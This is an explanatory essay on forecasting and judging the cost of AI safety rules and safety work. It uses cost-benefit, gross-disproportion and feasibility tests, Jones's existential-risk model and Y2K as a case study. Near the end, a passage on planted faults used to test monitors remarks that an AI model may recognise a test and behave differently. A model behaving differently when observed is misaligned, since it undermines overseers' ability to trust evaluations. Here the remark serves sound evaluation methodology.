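Forecasts for the EU's AI Act, or for the laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, can go wrong in the same ways. Take a hypothetical rule that requires developers to test every new model for dangerous abilities. Its yearly cost is a product of five numbers:

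total cost = developers × models per developer × share not tested already × share that comply × cost per model

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 20 | 20 |
| New models per developer | 5 | 8 |
| Share they would not have tested anyway | 100% | 50% |
| Share of those that comply | 100% | 70% |
| Cost of testing a model | $2 million | $1 million |
| Total cost | $200 million | $56 million |

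The forecast was more than three times the actual cost. Each test cost half as much as expected, but the other errors don't show that testing was cheaper. Developers would have tested half of the models anyway, so the rule cost less but also achieved less. The 30% that went untested reduced the cost only because developers broke the rule. It is fairer to compare the forecast with $80 million, the cost if all developers had complied. The regulator also underestimated the number of models, which the other errors hid.

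Cost forecasts for AI safety work may be further off than forecasts for factories, because both the methods and the amount of work change faster. An estimate of the cost per request based on Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers would have been about 24 times too high for their successor. But the total cost may not fall with the cost per request, because a developer whose traffic grows tenfold needs ten times as much screening, and a regulator may demand stricter screening as models become more capable.

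A rule that depends on a safeguard nobody has built is like the biofuel requirement. Suppose lawmakers assume that developers will soon have a reliable tool for finding hidden goals in a model, at a cost of $1 million per model. If the tool doesn't arrive, developers may have to hold models back, and the delay could cost hundreds of times the forecast. The regulator should therefore publish a second forecast for the case in which the tool fails. Morgenstern recommends also writing the fallback into the rule, for example by automatically relaxing the rule's requirements under stated conditions.

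Postponing a rule also changes what it costs. Harrington and colleagues describe an industry that predicts ruin, wins a delay, and then complies cheaply when the rule finally arrives. The forecast may have been right for the original date, and the delay may have given engineers time to find a cheaper method, so the low final cost doesn't prove that the industry was lying. If a legislature postpones an AI rule by two years, the regulator needs to make a new forecast rather than move the old figure to a later year.

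### Making a forecast that can be checked

Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the later review when the agency adopts the rule, because researchers who start afterwards often find that data are missing. A developer can do the same for its own safety measures. Anthropic's six-week hold on general releases, which began on 30 November 2026, illustrates what an analyst would record.

The record should begin with the baseline, which here is that Anthropic releases its next models on schedule and its competitors behave as they do now. The analyst should note the planned release dates, if Anthropic will disclose them, because a company that would have been late anyway loses less from a hold.

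The analyst then records the forecast and the numbers behind it. The estimate of about $770 million assumes a 42-day hold in which Anthropic loses all the sales that depend on the delayed models, which make up 10% of its revenue. If the analyst recorded only the $770 million, no one could tell later whether the 10% was wrong or the hold lasted longer than planned. If Anthropic extends the hold, the analyst should add a new forecast and keep the old one.

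The forecast also needs a range. If every customer waits, Anthropic loses only about $9 million in interest, so a six-week hold could cost from $9 million to $770 million in lost revenue and interest. If half the sales are lost and half are postponed, the cost is about $390 million. An analyst who thinks this is the most likely outcome should report it as the best estimate and label the $770 million as a maximum for six weeks. Harrington and colleagues give regulators similar advice for cases where the law leads them to estimate a maximum. An analyst who makes many forecasts can also check the ranges. If each is supposed to have an 80% chance of containing the actual cost, about eight in ten should contain it.

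The review should take place late enough for the effects to appear. In January the analyst can check how long the hold lasted, but will need a few months of sales data to see whether customers came back. A review at the end of June 2027 would cover both. It should use the same definition of cost as the forecast, and someone who didn't make the forecast should carry it out, because people are often reluctant to document their own mistakes.

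Finally, the record should list who supplied each number and what they stood to gain. Anthropic is the source for the length of the hold, and an outsider mostly has to rely on its revenue figures too. As with its stated costs, the company may prefer to give regulators a high figure and investors a low one. The 10% came from the analyst, who may also have a view about whether AI companies should slow down.

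## Turning a cost estimate into a decision

Even with a cost estimate based on a good forecast, a developer or regulator still has to decide whether to go ahead. Three decision rules are common, and they can lead to different decisions from the same figures.

Suppose a safety measure costs an AI developer $20 million a year. Without it, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm to people outside the company. The measure halves that chance, so the harm it prevents in an average year is:

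benefit = (1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $10 billion = $5 million

### One measure under three rules

Cost-benefit analysis expresses costs and benefits in money and compares them. The measure costs $15 million more than it saves, so the developer should not adopt it.

The law professor David Driesen distinguishes three versions of this rule in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011). The first requires only that benefits exceed costs. The second lets costs exceed benefits, as long as they don't do so grossly. The third, which economists prefer, is to tighten a measure until the last dollar spent prevents exactly a dollar of harm. If a basic monitor costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of harm, and a thorough one costs $4 million and prevents $6 million, both meet the first version. But the second $2 million prevents only $1 million of harm, so the basic monitor is the better choice under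 the third.

British safety law has used a rule like that, the gross disproportion test, since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. The court had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. It held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only after showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

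The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, divides the cost of a measure by its benefit and compares the ratio with a disproportion factor. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on the factor and HSE has no formula for it, but as a rule of thumb its inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. The ratio in the example is 20 ÷ 5 = 4, so the measure is required if the factor is 10 but not if it is 2 or 3.

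American workplace law uses feasibility analysis for toxic substances. The statute requires OSHA to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". In American Textile Manufacturers Institute v Donovan (1981), textile companies argued that OSHA should have weighed the costs of its limit on cotton dust against the benefits. The Supreme Court disagreed, and read "feasible" as "capable of being done". OSHA must therefore determine whether the technology exists and whether the industry can pay for it and survive. For Anthropic, $20 million is about 0.03% of a year's revenue. If the other developers are in a similar position, a feasibility rule requires the measure. The $5 million benefit doesn't affect the result, provided the risk is serious enough to regulate at all.

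| Rule | Highest yearly cost at which the rule requires the measure | Result at $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | $5 million | Rejected |
| Gross disproportion, factor 2 | $10 million | Not required |
| Gross disproportion, factor 3 | $15 million | Not required |
| Gross disproportion, factor 10 | $50 million | Required |
| Feasibility | Whatever the industry can pay without widespread closures | Required |

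An estimator can also use these limits to decide how precise to be. If the cost is between $12 million and $40 million, the measure would be rejected under cost-benefit analysis and required under a factor of 10, wherever in that range the cost falls, so a better estimate would not change either decision. With a factor of 3, the limit of $15 million falls inside the range, so a better estimate could change the decision.

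The decision can also depend on which options the estimator treats as feasible. If engineers could redesign the measure to cost $4 million, it would pass a cost-benefit test, so an estimator who assumes that nobody will redesign it is in effect rejecting it.

### What the British test counts

The rules about what goes into the ratio can matter as much as the disproportion factor. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* for inspectors, a company's own avoided losses are subtracted from the cost, and only avoided harm to others counts as a safety benefit. Suppose $4 billion of the $10 billion loss would fall on the developer itself. The measure then saves the developer $2 million a year, which reduces its cost to $18 million, and the benefit to others drops to $3 million. The ratio rises from 4 to 6. With a disproportion factor of 5, the developer would have to adopt the measure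 if outsiders bore all the harm, but not if the developer bore 40% of it.

HSE counts only costs that the company bears. If a safeguard wrongly refuses a customer's request, the total includes any sales the developer loses as a result, but not the customer's wasted time.

HSE applies the distinction between lost and postponed sales to delays. A company can still sell the oil that stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform, so it may count only the interest on the postponed sales and any extra operating costs. If lost production is the main argument against a measure, the company should also show that doing the work during a planned shutdown wouldn't change the result. Similarly, an AI developer that objected to two weeks of tests because of lost sales would have to explain why it couldn't run the tests alongside other work before the release.

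HSE discounts future safety benefits at 1.5% a year and future costs at 3.5%, so the benefits lose value more slowly. A benefit of $5 million in 20 years counts as $3.7 million today, instead of $2.5 million at the rate for costs.

HSE also limits how far a company can rely on an uncertain estimate. Some inputs may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has already used the most cautious values, exceeding the disproportion factor by less than that margin isn't a compelling reason to reject a measure. In the example, the true chance of an accident might be 3 in 1,000, which would lower the ratio from 4 to 1.3. Even with a disproportion factor of 2, the developer could not safely dismiss the measure, because 4 is only twice the limit and the estimate could be off by a factor of 3. A company also cannot use cost-benefit analysis to avoid established good practice unless its alternative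 is clearly at least as effective.

Even with a factor of 10, the required spending can be small if the accident is very unlikely. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk for the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 values, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000, which is a small sum for a chemical plant.

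Critics say the test leads to too much caution. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, says that in 2011 Britain's highest court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) says that nuclear regulators' guidance leads to safety upgrades with no health benefit. The guidance's target for the public's yearly radiation dose from nuclear sites is less than 1% of what an average person in Britain receives from all sources. The government planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. Its own summary of the test reverses the comparison, making the benefit grossly disproportionate to the cost, so a definition would probably help.

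### For and against feasibility analysis

Masur and Posner (2010), in *Against Feasibility Analysis*, want governments to stop using feasibility analysis. They studied an OSHA rule on chromium and an EPA rule on paper mills, and concluded that the method regulates both too much and too little and has no normative justification. In a hypothetical case of too much regulation, a feasibility rule requires a $20 million measure that prevents $1 million of harm because developers can afford it, while in a case of too little, it forbids a $300 million measure that would prevent $500 million of harm because the measure would close most of the industry.

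Driesen replies that this assumes what Masur and Posner need to prove. They define too much and too little regulation by comparing costs with benefits, so any other rule is bound to fail their test. He thinks it matters who pays. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and saves one worker from a painful death from cancer. If the industry sells a million televisions a year, each buyer pays $10 more and hardly notices. If the same $10 million cost closes factories and puts 10,000 people out of work, the damage is serious. Driesen would require the measure in the first case and accept a regulator's decision not to require it in the second, but cost-benefit analysis usually treats the two alike.

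He has evidence that losing a job is worse than the lost pay suggests. People who have lost a job are less happy even after they find another. Plant closures accounted for 43–49% of long-term employees' job losses in three US government surveys covering 2001–2007, so he thinks closures are a reasonable place to stop.

The weak point in Driesen's argument is his claim that widely spread costs deserve no weight. If a hundred rules each add $10 to the price of a television, together they add $1,000, but an agency that considers them one at a time will find each trivial. Driesen accepts that legislators may want to look back at the combined cost of a programme, but that doesn't help an agency decide on the next rule. *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, published soon after the Donovan decision, made a related objection. If OSHA regulated more substances less strictly, each life saved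 would cost less on average, so a decision meant to protect workers could leave them worse off. This objection is strongest where the agency's own time is scarce, because money that television buyers save doesn't automatically go to another safety measure.

Masur and Posner also doubt that closures are a good measure of job losses, because a firm can transfer workers when a plant closes or dismiss them while it stays open. They would count job losses directly and, if the losses matter, include the hardship they cause in the cost-benefit analysis. Driesen answers that an agency can't predict job losses without first predicting closures, and that nobody can put a reliable price on losing one's colleagues and sense of control. But even a rough price could distinguish his two cases. At $50,000 of hardship per job, closing the factories adds $500 million to the cost, while the more expensive televisions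 add nothing. An analyst who accepts such a price can account for jobs without ignoring the rule's benefits.

Driesen's best practical argument comes from OSHA's chromium rule, one of the two cases that Masur and Posner chose. OSHA considered six limits on the amount of chromium in workplace air, including these four:

| Limit, micrograms per cubic metre | Benefits in money | Costs |
|---|---|---|
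| 0.5 | $57 million to $1,496 million | $996 million to $1,033 million |
| 1 | $53 million to $1,382 million | $552 million to $570 million |
| 5 | $36 million to $896 million | $273 million to $282 million |
| 10 | $25 million to $584 million | $165 million to $170 million |

At all four limits, the costs fall within the range of possible benefits, so we can't use cost-benefit analysis to identify the best one without choosing among the benefit estimates. The choice was clear under feasibility analysis, because OSHA found that any limit stricter than 5 would destroy at least one industry and that 5 would close few plants or none.

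But a clear answer can still be wrong. Tightening the limit from 5 to 1 would cost about $280 million more and add between $17 million and $486 million of benefits. Feasibility analysis ignores that uncertainty rather than reducing it. In this case the choice of rule may not have mattered much, since Masur and Posner put the best limit between 1 and 10.

The rule is less clear when some plants would close. For paper mills, the EPA could choose among options that would close 2, 4 or 9 of 158 mills, and it chose the one that would close 2. Driesen suggests a legislature could define "widespread" closures in advance, for example as more than 10% of plants. By that definition, even the option that would have closed 9 mills was feasible, so the EPA should have been stricter.

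The answer also depends on how the regulator defines the industry. Suppose the $20 million measure applies to 5 large AI developers and 45 small ones, and would bankrupt 40 of the small ones. The measure is infeasible if the industry includes all 50 companies, but easily affordable if it includes only the 5 large ones. Driesen points out that cost-benefit analysis has the same problem. A US court reviewing a ban on asbestos products described the cost as $2–4 million per life saved for the industry as a whole, but $43–76 million for asbestos pipe. That breakdown was useful because it suggested banning the other products but not pipe. Redrawing the boundary of the AI industry, however, gives a regulator no new information about whether the measure is worthwhile.

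Masur and Posner add that the order of rules matters. If an industry can bear $100 million a year and an earlier rule already costs it $90 million, a $20 million measure is infeasible, however much harm it would prevent. A regulator who adopted the $20 million measure first would have to reject the $90 million rule instead.

Driesen's reason for stopping at closures is weaker for AI developers than for factories. Most of Anthropic's employees, for example, could probably find other work quickly. The larger loss from a closure might be to customers who depend on the company's models, and a count of closures and jobs would miss most of that. The British test avoids the question because the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds every company to the same standard, whether or not it can afford the measure.

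### "Technically feasible" in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Any risk that remains must be acceptable. The Act doesn't define "technically feasible".

The literal meaning of "technically feasible" does not include cost. If engineers know how to build the $20 million measure, it is technically feasible, whether it prevents $5 million of harm or $5,000. Article 50, on marking AI-generated content, supports this reading. It also uses the words "technically feasible", but separately lists the costs of implementation among the things to take into account, which suggests that legislators mentioned cost when they wanted it considered.

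A provider could reply that Article 9 covers only risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated", and that spending $20 million to prevent $5,000 of harm isn't reasonable. That reading brings back some weighing of costs and benefits, though the Act sets no ratio like HSE's. Until a court or regulator settles the point, an estimator should report the result under both readings.

Neither reading settles how likely a method must be to succeed before the provider has to try it. Suppose a new way to detect biased decisions has a 60% chance of success if the provider's engineers attempt it. Philosophers can describe that as a degree of feasibility, but the provider needs to know whether the law obliges it to try. The answer also affects the cost, because even a failed attempt uses the engineers' time.

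When the evidence is evenly balanced, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Edwards, the company must show that the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In American workplace law, OSHA must support its claim that a standard is feasible, and according to Masur and Posner, courts make this especially hard when the technology isn't yet on the market. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must demonstrate that it meets the requirements if a national authority makes a reasoned request. In practice, the provider would therefore have to explain why it left out a safeguard that others consider feasible.

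Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because it has records of its compute, staff and failed experiments that an outsider can't easily reconstruct. But proving that no method exists is hard, and a small company may spend more on the proof than on the safeguard. Requiring the developer to show what it tried, what happened and what similar companies do would be more manageable.

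Anthropic has voluntarily promised to try to match a competitor's much better safeguard if the cost is similar or lower. HSE's rule on good practice is similar but stricter, because a company can't avoid it by showing that the practice costs more than the harm it prevents.

### Jones's model of spending on existential risk

The same questions arise when a whole society decides how much to spend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies cost-benefit analysis to the risk that AI kills everyone. It values a life at $10 million, a typical figure for US agencies. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per capita.

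In the model, people give up some consumption for ten years, and the danger comes once, at the end. Spending lowers it according to a formula that can be written as:

remaining risk = starting risk × [(1 − a) + a × (1 − e)^Y]

Here a is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove, e is the share of that removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, and Y is total spending in years of GDP. Jones's main case starts with a 1% risk and sets both a and e to one half. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year. Over ten years, Y comes to about 1.58 and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%.

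Since nobody knows the right values, Jones drew 10 million combinations from wide ranges. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was optimal in 65.1% of them, and spending nothing was optimal in 33.1%. Average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these calculations. In a January 2025 draft, he wrote that spending at least 1% "is optimal" in most scenarios, and in March he changed this to "can be justified".

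The 65.1% is a share of the parameter combinations Jones chose to draw, not the probability that the spending is worthwhile. The result depends heavily on e, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, and he has no data for it. If e is 20% instead of 50%, optimal spending in the model is still 7.2% of GDP, but at 10% it is zero. Both e and a are assumptions about feasibility. Setting e at one half assumes that researchers could turn the money into working safeguards. For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, several hundred times the middle estimates of Anthropic's safety spending in 2025, and there may not be enough skilled researchers to use that much money well.

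The main case also fails an ordinary cost-benefit test on Jones's own figures. Average consumption is $56,000 per person, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $88,000. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to reach the opposite answer because it counts ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, but only one year of spending as the cost. With all ten years counted, and with life worth 120 years of consumption after Jones's adjustments for age and discounting, the first dollar of spending returns:

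−ln(1 − e) × a × starting risk × 120 = 0.69 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = $0.42

In the main case, the first dollar's cost is 2.4 times its benefit and later dollars return less, so cost-benefit analysis would recommend no spending. A regulator using a disproportion factor of 3 would still spend the first dollar, because that factor allows costs of up to three times the benefit.

Some spending can still be worthwhile after this correction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the first dollar returns $2.08. Including one future generation, which Jones treats as tripling the value at stake, raises the return at a 1% risk to $1.25. But if spending a year's GDP would remove only 10% of the removable risk, the first dollar returns just $0.32, even at a 5% starting risk. People who agree about the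 size of the risk can therefore disagree about how much to spend if they have different views of how much spending would reduce it.

Jones compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The comparison is also imperfect because people reduced the danger from Covid-19 by limiting economic activity, whereas his model assumes that AI development goes ahead and estimates only how much to spend on making it safer. The model doesn't include slowing development as an option, so it can't show whether a delay would reduce the risk by the same amount for less than $88,000 per person.

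## Trade-offs that a single cost figure hides

A decision rule needs a single cost, but two safety measures that each cost $20 million a year can differ in important ways. One may pay for itself within two years, while the other never does. Their costs may also be distributed differently, with one taking the same share of every developer's revenue and the other falling mainly on newcomers. An estimator can't include these differences in the total but can report them next to it.

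### Output now and output later

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies to explain why companies neglect work that prevents breakdowns. Their model starts from a simple relationship:

output = time spent on production × capability

Capability is how much each hour of work produces. Maintenance, training and fixing the causes of faults increase it after a delay, while wear and change reduce it. Cutting this preventive work therefore frees time for production immediately but lowers capability later. Repenning and Sterman call this pattern "better-before-worse".

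Suppose an AI developer's infrastructure team has 100 units of staff time a quarter and spends 20 on prevention, such as testing monitors and repairing training environments. The team's capability starts at 1, falls by 10% each quarter, and rises by 0.005 for each unit of prevention. Twenty units therefore keep it level, and the team produces 80 units of output. A manager then cuts prevention to 10 units.

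| Quarter after the cut | Capability | Output | Change from 80 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 90.0 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 85.5 | +5.5 | +15.5 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 81.5 | +1.5 | +17.0 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 77.8 | −2.2 | +14.8 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 71.6 | −8.4 | +0.9 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 66.5 | −13.5 | −23.7 |

The running total also measures the output that the manager would have given up by keeping the prevention work. Keeping it would have reduced total output by 10 units over one quarter and 14.8 over a year, but increased it by 23.7 over two years. An accountant who looks only at the first year will conclude that prevention reduces output.

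The result depends on how fast capability erodes. If capability fell by 2% a quarter instead of 10%, and 20 units of prevention still kept it level, the team would stay ahead for almost seven years after the cut. An estimator who claims that safety work pays for itself therefore needs evidence of the erosion rate, such as how often monitors break after staff skip maintenance.

When output starts to fall, managers often cut prevention again. If the manager in the example cut the remaining 10 units in quarter 4, output would jump to 86.5 and then drop to 77.8 a quarter later. The second cut would seem to have worked. Repenning and Sterman describe how managers learn the wrong lesson from such episodes. Suppose managers press staff for more output and get the equivalent of six extra hours a week from each person, two from shorter breaks and four from skipped training and maintenance. Managers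 who can't see the skipped work will overestimate the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. An analyst who infers the cost of safety work from output just after a cut makes a similar mistake.

The evidence comes from factories. At Du Pont plants that adopted a programme of planned maintenance by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants without it. Du Pont didn't choose the plants at random, so the better-run ones may have adopted the programme first. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, a similar programme raised maintenance costs by 30% in its first six months, but the average time between pump failures later rose from 12 months to 58. Repenning and Sterman report gains of $43 million a year against costs of $320,000. The $320,000 looks too small to include the early rise in maintenance costs, so the true return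 was probably lower. Repenning and Sterman also chose these two cases because they were successes, and most of the improvement efforts they studied failed.

The model fits safety work that also keeps the developer's own systems reliable. When Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments in April 2026 and found problems in more than 10% of them, fixing those problems could have improved later training as well as safety. But testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon probably won't raise the developer's output over any period, because its benefit is preventing harm to other people. The estimator should report the cost over a quarter, a year and several years, and say which parts of the work are likely to recover their cost.

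### Work that managers can and can't count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Its example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. The teachers may work harder on basic skills but neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

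For one measured task and one unmeasured task, their result can be written as:

best reward for an hour of measured work = (B₁ − s × B₂) ÷ (1 + R)

B₁ is the value to the employer of another hour of measured work, B₂ is the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and s is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra hour of measured work. R adjusts for risk, and grows with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay and with measurement error.

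Suppose an hour spent on evaluations for publication is worth $100 to an AI developer and an hour spent maintaining monitors is worth $150. If we ignore risk (R = 0) and the two tasks don't compete for the same people's time, the best reward for an hour of evaluations is the full $100. If each extra hour on evaluations takes half an hour from the monitors, the best reward falls to 100 − 0.5 × 150 = $25. With that trade-off, if an hour of maintenance were worth more than $200, the developer would do best to discourage further evaluations.

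Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a flat wage can be best even when one task can be measured well, if workers can switch freely between tasks and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. The result assumes that people do some work without a bonus. That seems reasonable for safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they care about it, but a flat wage would achieve little with staff who respond only to bonuses.

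A cost figure can improve while the unmeasured work gets worse. Suppose a safety team has 1,000 hours a month, splits them equally between evaluations and monitor maintenance, and publishes 50 evaluations. Its managers start to reward publication, so the team moves 200 hours from maintenance to evaluations and publishes 70. The team still works 1,000 hours, so its total hours per evaluation fall from 20 to about 14, but maintenance has lost 40% of its time.

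AI developers mostly publish things they can count, such as GPT-6 Astra's 0% result in OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their authority, or the share of Anthropic's research compute that goes to safety. If regulators ranked developers by that share, a developer could move up by running more compute-heavy tests and employing fewer researchers. These disclosures are consistent with the model, but they don't show that anyone has neglected unmeasured work. To test that, an analyst would need to know how staff time shifted after a developer changed what it rewarded.

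Holmstrom and Milgrom cite indirect support from other industries. Among electronics companies, for instance, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a company used its own sales force instead of independent agents. The model predicts this if a salesperson's job includes building goodwill, which is hard to measure.

Their model suggests giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A developer could have one team publish evaluations and another maintain monitors. That would stop individuals from neglecting maintenance to publish more, but executives could still hire for the team with the better statistics. An estimator can show such a shift by reporting maintenance hours and the date of each monitor's last test alongside the total cost. Hours measure only effort, so they don't prove that the monitors work.

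### Who bears the cost

Many safety rules cost every company about the same amount. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. The cost may also discourage new companies from entering the market, which would leave existing companies with less competition.

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, measured this effect for US cement makers after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. Existing plants had to obtain operating permits, which the industry estimated would cost $5–10 million each. New plants also had to undergo environmental certification, estimated to cost another $5–10 million.

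Ryan used data from 1980 to 1999 on when companies built, expanded and closed plants to infer the industry's costs. The average cost of entering the market rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million. He then simulated a typical market with two established companies and two possible entrants, once with the old entry costs and once with the new ones.

| Who is affected | Change with the higher entry costs, in present value |
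|---|---|
| Cement buyers | Lose about $63 million |
| Largest existing company | Gains about $33 million, before paying for its permit |
| Market as a whole | Loses about $30 million |

In the simulation, the market has four companies about 40% less often, and cement costs about 2% more. Ryan finds that the largest company gains if its permit costs less than $33 million, because it faces less competition. An engineering estimate would count the permit as a loss to that company.

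Multiplying the $30 million loss by 27 regional markets gives a national loss of about $810 million, with a standard error of $486 million. This figure leaves out the benefits of cleaner air, so it doesn't show that the law was a mistake. The estimated rise in entry costs is several times the $5–10 million that the industry expected certification to add. The difference could be a hidden cost of the rules or something else that made building plants harder after 1990. The standard error on the increase is $21 million, so the true rise could be quite small.

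The effect of safety costs on competition in AI depends on their size relative to other costs of entry. A $5 million compliance bill adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training programme, so it would probably deter few companies that can afford the training. A rule that required a large security team or months of delay could deter many more.

Legislators can also exempt small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under such a threshold, the $50 million developer in the example would pay nothing. A growing company might try to stay below the threshold, but if it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, another $25 million of revenue would cover the $5 million bill. The bigger drawback is that an exemption does nothing about the serious harm a small developer may still be able to cause.

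An estimator can show who pays with a table like the one for cement, with separate rows for large developers, small developers, possible entrants and customers. People protected from harm belong in the table too, even if the estimator can't put a value on their benefit.

### The year 2000 repairs

In the 1990s, companies and governments spent heavily to stop computers failing on 1 January 2000. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could treat 2000 as 1900. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, warns that the evidence for them is poor. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* put British spending at £20 billion. There were few serious failures, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented more.

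Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the country limited its repairs to critical systems, yet it had no significant trouble. Many small American businesses were also unprepared, and few reported failures. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited for systems to fail and then fixed them, except for a few that were too important to risk.

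Thomas replies that early repairs protected those who started late. Suppliers fixed products used in many countries, and better software tools cut the cost of repairing a line of code from $1–2 to a few pennies. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* also credits software patches that companies distributed worldwide. Quiggin finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that technicians had to check huge numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, shouldn't have copied Italy.

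If Thomas is right about the patches, waiting may have been the cheapest policy for Australia, but it couldn't have worked for every country at once because somebody had to pay for the first repairs. One country's repairs can therefore look like poor value in a national estimate even if the worldwide effort was worthwhile.

The comparison with Italy is also less clear than it seems. According to figures that Thomas quotes, spending in 1999 came to about $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Italy still spent about half as much as the United States by this measure. The full difference was probably larger, because the figures cover only 1999 and the United States had started earlier.

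The two also disagree about what people could have known beforehand. Quiggin cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 35% of failures would occur during 1999 and the rest in 2000. He knew of no critical system that failed in 1999, so his best estimate was that none would have failed in 2000 either, even without further repairs. That puts too much weight on one year without failures. If three critical failures had been expected in 1999, there would still have been a 5% chance of none. On Gartner's proportions, three failures in 1999 would imply five or six in 2000. Repairs made before 1999 may also have reduced the number of failures that year.

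Neither man is neutral. Thomas led year 2000 services for the consultancy Deloitte, and Quiggin had criticised the repairs in the press before 2000. A proper evaluation might have settled some of the argument, but Quiggin says the Australian government published only a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits.

It is more useful to ask which systems deserved repairs in advance than whether the whole programme was wasted. Checking a system beforehand is worthwhile if:

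cost of checking < chance of failure × extra cost of letting it fail first

The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which about three had a fault. If each check cost $10,000, testing them all was worthwhile only if a failure would have cost more than about $2.8 million. A failure in a food factory might cost that much if it made customers ill, but a failed bus ticket machine would not. Some failures did serious harm. In Britain, software at nine hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Waiting for systems to fail before fixing them is reasonable only when people can repair the harm, and much of the harm that AI safety work tries to prevent can't be repaired.

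Quiggin blames the overspending on incentives. Managers who waited risked blame or a lawsuit if something failed, whereas those who overspent could credit the repairs if nothing failed. Repenning and Sterman found the opposite problem in factories, where prevention earned no credit and companies did too little of it. The results probably differed because the year 2000 problem had a fixed date and worldwide publicity, while nobody outside a factory cares whether its pumps are maintained regularly. An AI developer could make both mistakes by testing too much for dangers in the news and neglecting monitors that nobody asks about.

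### Evidence that can stand in for the missing event

Near misses, planted faults and comparison groups provide indirect evidence of the harm that safety work prevents.

A **near miss** is a failure that somebody stops before it does serious harm. In one case that Thomas quotes, software at an aluminium plant couldn't handle the 366th day of 1996 and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which used the same software, heard about the shutdown in time to override the system by hand, so the damage at the first plant shows what they avoided.

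Estimators rarely have such a close match, so they have to guess how many near misses would have become accidents. Suppose a developer records 20 near misses a year, and each accident would cost $50 million. Stopping them saves $100 million a year if one in ten would have become an accident, but $10 million if one in a hundred would have. The number recorded also depends on how closely people look and whether they report what they find. Engineers at one company that Repenning and Sterman studied called their weekly progress meeting the "liars club", because everyone hid known defects, hoping a colleague's would be discovered first.

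**Planted faults** are known problems that a developer puts into a system to see how many its safeguards catch. They help to interpret a monitor that never raises an alarm. If it catches 18 of 20 planted faults and no real ones, there was probably little to catch. If it catches only 2 of the 20, its silence means almost nothing. When the monitor does find real faults, the estimator can also work out roughly how many it missed:

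total real faults ≈ real faults found ÷ share of planted faults caught

If a monitor catches 90% of planted faults and finds 9 real ones, there were about 10 real faults and it missed about one. This assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, but people tend to plant the kinds they already know about. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

Before 2000, engineers tested computer systems for date errors by setting their clocks forward. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. In Sweden, the same kind of test shut down a nuclear reactor. Such tests show that a system will fail, but not how much harm the failure would do. For the reactor, the main loss might have been electricity.

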